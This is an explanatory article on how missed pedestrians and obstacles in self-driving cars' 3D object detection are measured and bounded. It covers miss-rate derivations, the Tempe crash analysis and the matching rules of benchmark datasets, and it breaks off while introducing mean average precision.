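# Safety requirements for 3D object detection in self-driving cars: how missed pedestrians and obstacles are measured and regulated

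## How a self-driving car detects objects, and how it misses them

3D object detection finds the vehicles, people and obstacles around a car from its sensor data. It reports each one as a box with a position, a size, a heading and a class such as "pedestrian". In most self-driving cars, the software that plans the path works from these boxes, though some newer driving models plan a path directly from sensor data. If the detector reports no box for a pedestrian, the car may fail to brake. Since no detector finds everything, safety requirements set out how often a system may miss people and obstacles, under what conditions, and what evidence its developer must produce before and after the car reaches public roads.

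### Who is watching the road

Missing an object matters most when no human is there to compensate. The usual terms for who is driving come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system steers, brakes or does both while a human driver stays responsible. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving with no human watching the road, although at Level 3 someone must be ready to take over on request. Because of this difference, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sets stricter criteria for an ADS than for Level 2 systems in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

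The levels of driving automation don't include automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment, but people usually count it as driver assistance because it leaves the driver just as responsible. The levels depend on the role that designers give the human, regardless of what the human does, so someone who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still counts as the driver.

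Every ADS short of Level 5 also has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and times of day its engineers designed it for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, adds whether particular traffic or road features are present. A miss rate means little without an ODD, because a detector that finds nearly every pedestrian on a dry afternoon may do much worse on the same street on a rainy night.

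### From sensor data to the brakes

Self-driving cars detect objects mainly with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and fine detail, and they are the only one of the three that can read a traffic light. But they need light, and a single image does not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate how far away a pedestrian is. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points with measured positions, day or night. The points thin out with distance, so a pedestrian far away may return only a few. Radar does the same with radio waves. It reaches further than lidar and directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, but it captures the object's shape only roughly.

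The detector, a trained neural network, turns these data into boxes, each with a confidence score. The method varies among the models that Liao, Cheng and colleagues tested in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026). For example, PointPillars sorts lidar points into vertical columns and then processes the result much like an image. CenterPoint searches an overhead map for the centres of objects, then works out their size and heading. BEVFusion adds camera data to the same kind of map.

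Next, a tracker links the boxes over time. If the pedestrian's box moves 14 cm between two frames a tenth of a second apart, she is walking at 1.4 m/s. The tracker can also continue her track through a few frames in which the detector misses her. Prediction software then uses her class and track to predict paths she might take, and the planner compares those paths with the car's own. If they cross, it slows the car or steers around her. Errors early in this chain are hard to correct later. Liao and colleagues point out that a planner cannot reliably avoid obstacles that the detector has missed, misplaced or made too small, unless it drives so cautiously that the car becomes much less useful.

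### Recall, precision and overlap

Suppose a street has ten pedestrians, and engineers set the detector to discard every box with a confidence score below 0.5. Nine boxes remain, and eight of them match real pedestrians. The detector has made two misses (false negatives) and one false alarm (false positive). Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, is 8/10, or 80%. Precision, the share of reported boxes that are real, is 8/9, or about 89%.

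Now lower the threshold to 0.2. Fifteen boxes remain and nine of them match. Recall rises to 90%, precision drops to 60%, and the car has six phantom pedestrians to deal with. The tenth person, behind a parked van, has no box at any threshold. So a figure for recall on its own says little until one knows the threshold and the false alarms that came with it. (Average precision, the usual benchmark score, sums up this trade-off over all thresholds.)

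The example also takes for granted that everyone agrees on what a "match" is. The commonest rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and the true box divided by the area or volume that they cover together:

IoU = overlap / (predicted box + true box − overlap)

Seen from above, a car might be 4 m by 2 m. If the predicted box is off by 0.4 m along the car's length, it overlaps the true box by 7.2 m² and the two boxes together cover 8.8 m², so the IoU is 7.2/8.8, or 0.82. The same 0.4 m error with a pedestrian's box, 0.8 m by 0.8 m, gives an IoU of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the car counts as detected but the pedestrian counts as missed, although the position error is the same. Some benchmarks avoid this by measuring the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes instead.

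### Six ways to be wrong

Recall and precision count only hits and errors, which hides some important differences. A pedestrian is missed outright when no box matches them. A detection can also come too late, such as when the box first appears at 20 m but the car needed it at 40 m.

A box in the wrong position may still count as a correct detection. Liao and colleagues illustrate this with two imperfect boxes for a truck ahead, both with the same IoU. One box is too far away and doesn't cover the near end of the truck, so a planner using it would treat the space occupied by that end as free road.

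In a classification error, the box is in the right place but the label is wrong. Benchmarks that score each class separately count a pedestrian labelled "vehicle" twice, as a missed pedestrian and as a false vehicle. The effect on the planner depends on how the prediction software uses the label. A lost track is an error in the next stage, tracking. The detector may report a box in every frame, but the tracker fails to link them and treats the pedestrian as a new object with no speed estimate or history.

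A false alarm is a box drawn where there is no object. It can make the car brake hard for no reason, which endangers whoever is driving behind. It also creates an indirect risk, because engineers who want fewer false alarms raise thresholds or delay braking, and both make it harder for the car to respond to a real person.

### How early is early enough

Whether a detection comes in time depends on the distance that the car needs to stop:

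d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay between the moment the pedestrian becomes detectable and the moment the brakes start to slow the car, and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 6.9 m before it starts to slow and 16.1 m while braking, about 23 m in all. If the tracker needs three more frames at ten frames a second to confirm the object, that adds 4 m. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and at 100 km/h the total is about 78 m. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 39 m to stop from 50 km/h instead of 23 m. Missing a pedestrian at 80 m is therefore harmless on a dry city street if the detector finds the person soon afterwards, but possibly fatal on a fast road.

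Requiring a car to stop completely is stricter than requiring it to avoid a collision, because a car that only slows down may give someone crossing the road time to get clear.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is still an unusually detailed public account of a perception failure.

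The car, a modified Volvo SUV, ran an automated driving system (ADS) that was still in development. The software did all the driving, while an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber limited its Tempe tests to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h), ordinary roads rather than highways, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but it allowed testing in the dark. The crash happened within these limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), and the ADS reported no sensor fault.

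Radar registered the woman first, 5.6 s before impact, when she was about 107 m away. Lidar followed 0.4 s later, close to the limit of its range. In the forward camera's recording she becomes visible only about 2 s before impact, though investigators who went to the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the dash-camera video. The car therefore had data on her in good time. But the software kept changing its classification:

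| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
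| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the same crash explains how the labels led the software to mispredict the woman's path. The software predicted an object's path from a typical goal for its class and from its earlier positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object of class "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so each new label erased the evidence that the woman was walking steadily from the side towards the car's lane.

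The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and that label would not have been enough by itself to predict that she would cross. The design gave pedestrians no explicit goal away from a crosswalk, and it could predict a crossing there only from the observed velocity of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian.

This system would score well as an obstacle detector, because it tracked something at her position from 107 m until the impact, but as a pedestrian detector it had a recall of zero for her. Neither score would have revealed the actual fault, which was that the system did not keep her track when it changed her classification.

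The predicted path did not cross the car's own until 1.2 s before impact. The car was then travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and, judging from the logged speeds, was a little over 20 m from the point of impact. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², and at that rate the formula gives a stopping distance of almost 27 m, even with no delay. Uber had also capped how fast the braking could build up, at 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed 1.4 s to reach full permitted braking. Police estimated that the road and the vehicle allowed braking at 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², which would have shortened the stopping distance to about 21 m, again with no delay.

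The ADS did not brake hard. If avoiding a crash required harder braking than the system permitted, the ADS was designed to suppress braking for one second so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it added this pause because it feared false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. If permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the ADS would sound an alert and slow down gently, without braking fully to reduce the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. By a rough calculation that ignores the limit on how quickly braking could build up, braking at 7 m/s² from the 1.2 s mark would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 mph.

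The car needed about 39 m to stop fully from its earlier speed of 20 m/s, assuming a half-second delay and Uber's own limit on braking. The planner therefore needed a correct prediction of the object's path about 2 s before impact. At 2.5 s before impact, the predicted path was that of a bicycle riding along the next lane.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's walk. Its system avoided the collision in 17, mostly by slowing enough for her to get past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours the system. But a British research centre restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and also found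 that the standard car either stopped in time or lost much of its speed.

Uber changed its software before it resumed testing that December. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, dropped the one-second pause, and braked even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber ran the crash data through this version and reported that it classified the woman correctly at 88 m and began braking more than 4 s before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the faults were in the software, not the sensors, but much weaker evidence of how the new version would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber's engineers knew this case when they made the changes.

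The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about 6 s until 1 s before impact. Her line of sight to the pedestrian was clear from the first radar detection onwards. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators to expect this, but its driving software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

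## From an acceptable crash rate to an allowed rate of missed objects

Nobody can judge a miss rate by looking at the detector alone. Missing one parked car in twenty matters little to a delivery robot at walking pace and a great deal to a lorry on a motorway. Engineers therefore start with the vehicle, decide how often it may crash, and work backwards to the detector. In its simplest form the calculation is

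crashes per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × probability that misses turn an encounter into a crash

If the left side is set to a target and the encounter rate on the right is measured, the last term becomes a limit on misses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same split, found in an annex of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the system is broken. The annex's example limits how many collisions late or missed detections may cause per distance driven.

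Calculating an allowed miss rate from a crash rate takes only simple multiplication, but the results can differ by factors of thousands. They differ mostly because people count misses differently (by frame, by object or by hour) and disagree on whether to treat each missed frame as independent of the one before.

### Where the target comes from

Safety targets for automated cars usually start from the human crash rate. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (BMW Group and ten other companies, 2019) aimed for a "positive risk balance" compared with average human driving. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) took one severe crash per 10⁵ hours as the human average and suggested that an automated car should be 10 to 100 times better. This gives a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours, where a failure is a collision.

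A crash rate has the advantage that it measures harm directly. But the average depends heavily on which roads, which drivers and which crashes go into it, and a motorway figure is no guide to a city centre full of pedestrians. It also says nothing about who gets hit. A car could beat the human average overall while doing worse than humans for people on foot, unless its developer sets a separate target for them. The multiplier is a policy choice, since nothing in the mathematics favours 10 over 100. (A later section covers what the law treats as acceptable.)

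Mori (2024), in *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*, instead used human perception as the minimum standard. Mori argues that road law assumes human drivers without stating how well they must see, so it implicitly accepts human eyesight. The thresholds come from psychology experiments. People take about 150 ms to recognise that an object is present, so the detector may miss a new object for that long, but not afterwards. The reported distance may be up to 15% too short, because people misjudge distances by at least that much, but it must not be too long, because that could cause a crash.

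This approach applies directly to the detector and needs neither crash statistics nor a model of the planner. It also defines "in time", which a crash rate does not. However, a rule of no misses after 150 ms isn't a rate, and no amount of testing can confirm that a detector never misses. The rule also overstates human performance because it leaves out lapses of attention, which human crash rates include. Mori found no human equivalent of losing an object while watching it, but drivers do look away, as the operator in Tempe did for about five seconds.

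Railways have the same difficulty. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) lists several measures of how well a train driver spots obstacles, including error rate, reaction time and the distance at which the driver notices the object. An automated system could match the driver on one of these and fall short on another.

For a numerical limit on misses, the crash rate is the more useful start, because one can divide it up among causes.

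### A limit for motorway driving

Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel and its driving subsidiary Mobileye, published one of the clearest derivations. Their model has two factors:

λ = λₚ × pₛ

Here λ is the number of crashes per hour, λₚ is the number of perception errors per hour, and pₛ is the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error leads to a crash. They counted only errors that could cause a collision with severe or fatal injuries, and for the motorway they considered only missed vehicles. They left out false alarms because a phantom obstacle would do comparable harm only if it caused hard braking for a full second with another car less than 20 m behind at 130 km/h.

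The human baseline comes from German motorways in 2019. It treats 19,980 crashes over 252.8 billion km as severe, or one per 12.7 million km. At an assumed average speed of 100 km/h, that is one severe crash per 1.3 × 10⁵ hours. Official totals of injury crashes usually include crashes with only minor injuries. If this count does too, severe crashes are rarer than the baseline suggests and the limit should be stricter.

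The situation probability comes from HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. Oboril and colleagues called a situation dangerous if the car ahead was braking, or if the car behind it was less than five seconds from hitting it.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
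| 100 to 130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130 to 180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All speeds | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

About one severe miss in five therefore leads to a crash. (The paper's text prints 0.176 for this factor, which is the value for the middle speed range alone. Its final limits use the correct 0.199.) For a target of one crash per 10⁶ hours, the allowed rate is

λₚ = 10⁻⁶ / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour

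or one severe miss in 200,000 hours of driving. Merely matching the human baseline would allow one in about 26,000 hours. Proving either by driving would take far longer than any ordinary test programme, a problem for a later section.

The model assumes that misses and dangerous situations are independent, which is doubtful because rain and heavy traffic can make both more likely. In the worst case, where every severe miss happens in a dangerous situation, pₛ would rise from 0.199 to 1, so the crash rate would rise only fivefold and the limit would tighten to 10⁻⁶ per hour. The HighD figures also describe human drivers, and an automated car that keeps longer gaps would spend less time in dangerous situations and could be allowed more misses.

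The model also gives the whole crash budget to perception, on the assumption that a formal safety model keeps the planner from making dangerous decisions. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) suggests that this gives perception too much. In its simulations, the driving software failed on between one in a million and one in 100,000 of the hazards that the car had detected correctly and in time. These failures accounted for most of the total risk because perception failures were rare. The balance depends on the assumed failure rates, but the planner clearly needs a share of the budget. Giving it half would halve the limit on misses.

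### Seventeen frames or three misses

Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction, from a real detector to a crash rate. They tested the lidar detector PointPillars on a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Its 25,200 frames cover 1.4 hours at five frames a second. For each undetected vehicle, they assumed the worst case, in which it was standing still while their own car drove at the highest permitted speed.

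They found three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Dividing 17 by 1.4 hours gives 12.1 errors per hour. (The paper prints "errors/second", which would be 3,600 times higher.) Multiplying the hourly rate by 0.199 gives 2.4 crashes an hour, or one every 25 minutes.

But a car that overlooks one vehicle for six frames can hit it only once. Counting three events instead of 17 frames gives

3 / 1.4 h × 0.199 ≈ 0.43 crashes per hour

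or one every 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their own example, one miss lasting 500 frames and 100 misses lasting five frames each produce the same error rate, although the consequences would be very different. Events are the better unit here, because these three lasted 1.1 seconds on average, long enough to delay braking seriously. A count of events would be misleading if most of them were single frames that the tracker could bridge.

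Neither result describes a commercial robotaxi. PointPillars is a 2019 lidar-only detector that found about 90% of objects in this test, and Oboril and colleagues chose it only to illustrate the method. They used the Lyft recordings in place of motorway data because no public motorway dataset was large enough. Three events are too few for a precise rate, but even the more favourable result is about 55,000 times worse than the human baseline, and a more precise count would not close that gap.

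### A stopped car ahead

Oboril's model does not account for the tracker's ability to bridge missed frames. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) included the tracker in a method called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. ISCaP supplies the part of the argument that connects vehicle crashes to detector errors.

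The method divides the acceptable crash rate among known hazardous situations and reserves part of it for situations nobody has thought of. For each known situation, it multiplies three probabilities: that the situation occurs, that the detector then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and that those errors lead to a crash. Salay and colleagues applied the method to a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. They again used PointPillars, this time on KITTI, a dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight.

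Under normal braking of 2.01 m/s², the car starts to slow about 35 m from the stopped vehicle and needs 5.5 seconds to stop. At ten frames a second, the detector has 55 chances to detect the vehicle. The tracker loses it only after nine missed frames in a row. Then the planner stops braking and, in the worst case, accelerates. Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that the most dangerous point for this is 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle. Interrupting the braking there for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, is enough to make a crash unavoidable even with emergency braking. So the detector must miss the vehicle in at least 9 + 5 = 14 of the 55 frames for a crash to become unavoidable.

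If each frame is an independent trial with miss probability p, the probability of 14 or more misses follows from the binomial distribution:

P = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

PointPillars missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes, which had more than ten objects within 40 m. To allow for chance in the samples, Salay and colleagues used the upper ends of the 99% confidence intervals, 6.7% and 11%. With these rates, the formula bounds the probability of a dangerous run of misses at 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for an ordinary approach and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for a crowded one. Weighting these by how often each kind of scene occurs gives an overall bound of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous run of misses in 10,000 approaches.

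Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of this bound, even though they make up at most 4.3% of scenes and had the lower measured miss rate. Their miss rate was measured on only 67 frames, which leaves a wide margin of error that the binomial formula magnifies. Using the measured rates without a margin of error would give about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, roughly 170 times lower. Collecting more frames of crowded streets would have been the easiest way to improve this safety case.

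Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped vehicle at every intersection, with intersections 500 m apart. The car travels 1.11 m per frame, so about one frame in 450 ends an approach. They also assumed that every run of 14 misses causes a crash. The final bound is

1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame

The targets of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ discussed above are per hour, and an hour contains 36,000 frames, so this figure is not as close to them as it looks. A car at 40 km/h makes 80 such approaches an hour, so at 10⁻⁴ crashes per approach it would crash 0.008 times an hour, or once every 125 hours. A target of one crash in a million hours is 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per frame. Any failure rate for a detector needs a unit, and a rate per frame also needs the frame rate.

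One crash in 125 hours is an upper bound for a single scenario, and some of its assumptions are pessimistic. Most intersections have no stopped car waiting, and 14 scattered misses would often do no harm because the tracker would keep following the object through them. A low-speed collision with a stopped car is also less serious than the motorway crashes in Oboril's baseline, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

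### When misses come together

Solving the binomial formula for the allowed miss rate gives a suspiciously good result. If misses really were independent, a detector that missed 3.8% of frames would cause only one crash of this kind in a million hours, because 14 independent misses in 5.5 seconds are very unlikely. A 2019 research model could almost meet that target.

Misses in consecutive frames are not independent, though. The frames show nearly the same scene from nearly the same place, so whatever hid the vehicle in one will probably hide it in the next. Salay and colleagues argue that assuming independence is reasonable for typical cars, but that a detector that misses an unusual car once is likely to miss it in every later frame too. They also treat position errors as independent when rain causes them, but not when the other car's surface reflects laser light poorly.

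Oboril's results also suggest that misses cluster. The 17 severe missed frames fell into only three runs, which would be very unlikely if misses occurred at random.

To see the effect on ISCaP, suppose that one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is so unusual that the detector misses it in every frame. The average miss rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in a sample of about 1,500 frames. But the car meets 80 stopped vehicles an hour, so it hits one of these vehicles every 12.5 hours. Adding the crashes allowed by the original bound gives one crash every 11 hours.

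The table shows this and other cases. All but the first row use the upper confidence limits from the published case study.

| How misses fall | Dangerous approaches | Time between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, at the measured miss rates | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 21,000 hours |
| Independent, at the upper limits (the published bound) | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 125 hours |
| The same, but one vehicle in 1,000 is never detected | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 11 hours |
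| In blocks of five frames | 0.037 | 20 minutes |
| A vehicle missed once is missed throughout | 0.070 | 11 minutes |

The average single-frame miss rate is nearly the same in the last four rows, yet the crash rate varies by a factor of 700. The row with blocks of five exaggerates the danger, because the tracker could bridge a half-second gap if another did not follow immediately. The last row does not exaggerate it, because a vehicle that the detector never reports has no track to continue, and the car will hit it unless another sensor or another part of the software intervenes.

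To meet a target of one crash in a million hours, at most one stopped vehicle in 80 million could go undetected in this way. A detector's average miss rate over frames gives almost no indication of whether it meets this limit.

Driving simulations also show that the length of each gap in detection matters more than the total number of missed frames. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle while its perception dropped out at random. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further reduction. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate.

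*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulates deliberate lidar attacks that make the vehicle ahead disappear from a car's perception. When the vehicle disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as new and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Because the attacks were deliberate, the collision rate does not predict everyday driving. But the critical gap of 0.4 seconds is close to the 0.48 seconds that Salay and colleagues calculated by a different method. Both results depend on how the software handles an object's history, which was also the fault in Tempe.

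More sensors help only if they fail at different times. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 times. If the same pedestrians are hard for both to detect, such as those mostly hidden behind parked vans, this could happen as often as once in 100 times. Berk et al. (2018) set out to measure how far errors depend on each other across sensor types, since the reliability of the whole system cannot be calculated from the reliability of each sensor alone.

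### Derivations from 2025 and 2026

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies the same steps to the stopped-car case, using YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf camera detector, and images from varied weather and times of day. After the two groups of conditions in which the detector was least reliable were excluded, the miss rate was 23% and the bound was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 crashes an hour. This bound is 2,300 times the ISCaP result.

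The real difference between the camera and lidar detectors is about threefold, not 2,300-fold. Salvi and colleagues describe the tracker and its 14 frames but then count every missed frame as a crash, which in effect assumes that a vehicle missed once is missed throughout. On that assumption, the lidar detector's bound would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, which gives the threefold difference. The camera detector would still fail the requirement if its misses were assumed to be independent. A crash takes 14 misses in 55 frames, or 25%, and a detector that misses 23% of frames at random reaches that number in about 40% of approaches.

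A more detailed top-down derivation comes from aviation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allowed the system to miss signs with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Since an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, Pai halved this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. The camera takes 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if it detects it in at least six. If misses are independent between images, a miss rate of 12.4% per image meets the target exactly, and Pai set the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

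A requirement to find 90% of signs in single images seems lenient for a safety system, but it is possible for two reasons. First, the pilot is still watching, so the warning is only a second line of defence, whereas an automated driving system has no human backup. Second, the calculation again treats images as independent. Pai concedes that they are not, but argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements and that engineers must test the finished system on real, correlated sequences.

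That defence works only if developers test the target for whole sequences as well as the one for single images. A detector that missed the same 10% of signs in every image and detected all the others would meet the 10% limit per image, but it would overlook signs 500 times more often than the safety assessment allows. Pai's list of requirements includes both targets.

Some requirements for cars already combine the two. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes an emergency braking system for pedestrians, built and tested in simulation. Its detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it must also not miss any pedestrian within 80 m more than once. Even if misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would miss a pedestrian more than once in about 4% of sequences, while the rule allows only 1%. To comply, it would have to miss the pedestrian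 in only about 3% of frames. If misses come in runs, the rule catches many that an average over frames would hide.

The 7% is weakly justified because SMIRK's developers adapted their requirements from earlier research on pedestrian detection and did not calculate them from a crash target. Pai makes the same criticism of that earlier research, which gives sensible-looking limits but only partly explains how they follow from a safety goal. Without a link to a safety goal, nobody can tell whether 7% is too strict or far too lenient.

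*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026) derives a limit on wrong detections from the risk that the vehicle manufacturer allocates to the detector. Engineers meet this limit by raising the confidence threshold, but a higher threshold also discards real objects. The paper therefore calls for a second target, derived from the same acceptable risk, for the minimum share of real cars that must reach the planner.

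The paper also tested whether a limit verified in one set of conditions still held in others. Most of these tests gave a clear yes or no when each frame counted as one observation, but almost none did when each whole sequence counted as one, because that reduces hundreds of similar frames of one car to a single observation.

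## Counting misses on benchmark datasets

Oboril, Salay and their colleagues measured misses on public datasets, as do most researchers who publish a miss rate. The makers of a dataset record street scenes, and annotators draw a box around each object. A scoring program then compares the detector's boxes with the annotators'. Someone must first decide which people to include, how accurate a box must be and which confidence threshold to use. These decisions can change the number of misses as much as a better detector would.

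### Four datasets

The best-known datasets for 3D detection differ in size, sensors and rules:

| Dataset | Sensors | Size at release | Labelled frames | Rule for matching a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | Forward cameras, lidar | 1.5 hours, Karlsruhe | 15,000 | IoU of at least 0.5 |
| nuScenes (2019) | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 5.5 hours, Boston and Singapore | 40,000 | Centres within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m |
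| Waymo Open Dataset (2019) | Cameras, lidar | 5.5 hours, three US cities | 200,000 | IoU of at least 0.5 |
| Argoverse 2 (2021) | Cameras, lidar | About 4 hours, six US cities | 150,000 | Centres within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m |

KITTI has no night or rain, and its annotators labelled only what the front camera could see. The benchmark's official page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, lists 80,256 labelled objects. nuScenes came from nuTonomy, a driverless taxi company now called Motional. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. Of the labelled frames, 12% are from night and 19% are from rain. The average frame contains seven pedestrians and 20 vehicles.

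nuScenes has labels for only two frames a second, while the Waymo Open Dataset and Argoverse 2 have ten. A detection gap as long as the critical 0.48 seconds in the stopped-car example can fall entirely between two labelled frames of nuScenes, where nobody would count it.

The datasets also define pedestrians differently. In Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* rules, a pedestrian is anyone who is not driving or riding a vehicle, including people who are sitting or lying down. nuScenes has separate labels for adults, children, construction workers and police officers, but its benchmark merges them into one class. Its pedestrian score therefore can't show whether a detector misses children more often than adults.

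### What counts as a match

KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset match boxes by overlap, requiring an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. In the earlier example, a position error of 0.4 m was enough for a pedestrian detection to fall below the threshold. nuScenes and Argoverse 2 use the distance between box centres instead.

Caesar and colleagues scored the same detectors under both matching rules. With overlap matching, the camera-only detectors scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, because they often misjudge distance by more than the width of a person. With a 2 m limit on centre distance, one of the two, MonoDIS, clearly beat the other and outperformed the lidar detectors on bicycles.

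The amount of overlap required also greatly affects the score. On JRDB, a Monash University leaderboard for detecting people around a mobile robot, one detector's score falls from 74.9% to 48.5% to 7.5% as the required overlap increases.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) used a distance limit of 2 m in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. They point out that if a detector places an object 2.1 m from its true position, the object counts as missed, although a real planner might cope with the error. The displaced box also counts as a false alarm because it matches nothing. Under the four limits of nuScenes, this box fails at 0.5, 1 and 2 m and passes at 4 m.

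The rule can also be too lenient. Suppose a woman is standing at the edge of the lane and the detector puts her 1.9 m to the side, on the pavement. With a 2 m limit she counts as detected, but the car might not brake for her.

### Average precision, step by step

After matching boxes, the program can calculate average precision (AP). Suppose a street has five pedestrians, one crossing 15 m ahead of the car and four on the pavement. Detectors A and B each report five boxes. The program sorts each detector's boxes by confidence, works down the list, and recalculates precision and recall after every box.

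| Rank | Detector A finds | Detector B finds | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person crossing, 15 m | Pavement, 10 m | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 2 | Pavement, 10 m | Pavement, 18 m | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 3 | Pavement, 18 m | Pavement, 25 m | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 4 | False alarm | False alarm | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 5 | Pavement, 25 m | Pavement, 38 m | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

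AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each pedestrian found adds 0.2 to recall, and the fifth adds nothing because neither detector ever finds all five:

AP = 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.80 + 0) = 0.76

Both detectors score 0.76. But A misses someone on the pavement 38 m away, while B misses the person crossing in front of the car. The formula contains nothing about where an object is, so it cannot tell these detectors apart. (The next section covers scores that weight errors by danger.)

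Benchmarks differ in how they score the precision-recall curve. nuScenes, for example, ignores the parts where precision or recall is below 10%, because they are noisy, and rescales the rest.

### From AP to the nuScenes Detection Score

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. In nuScenes, it also averages over the four distance limits:

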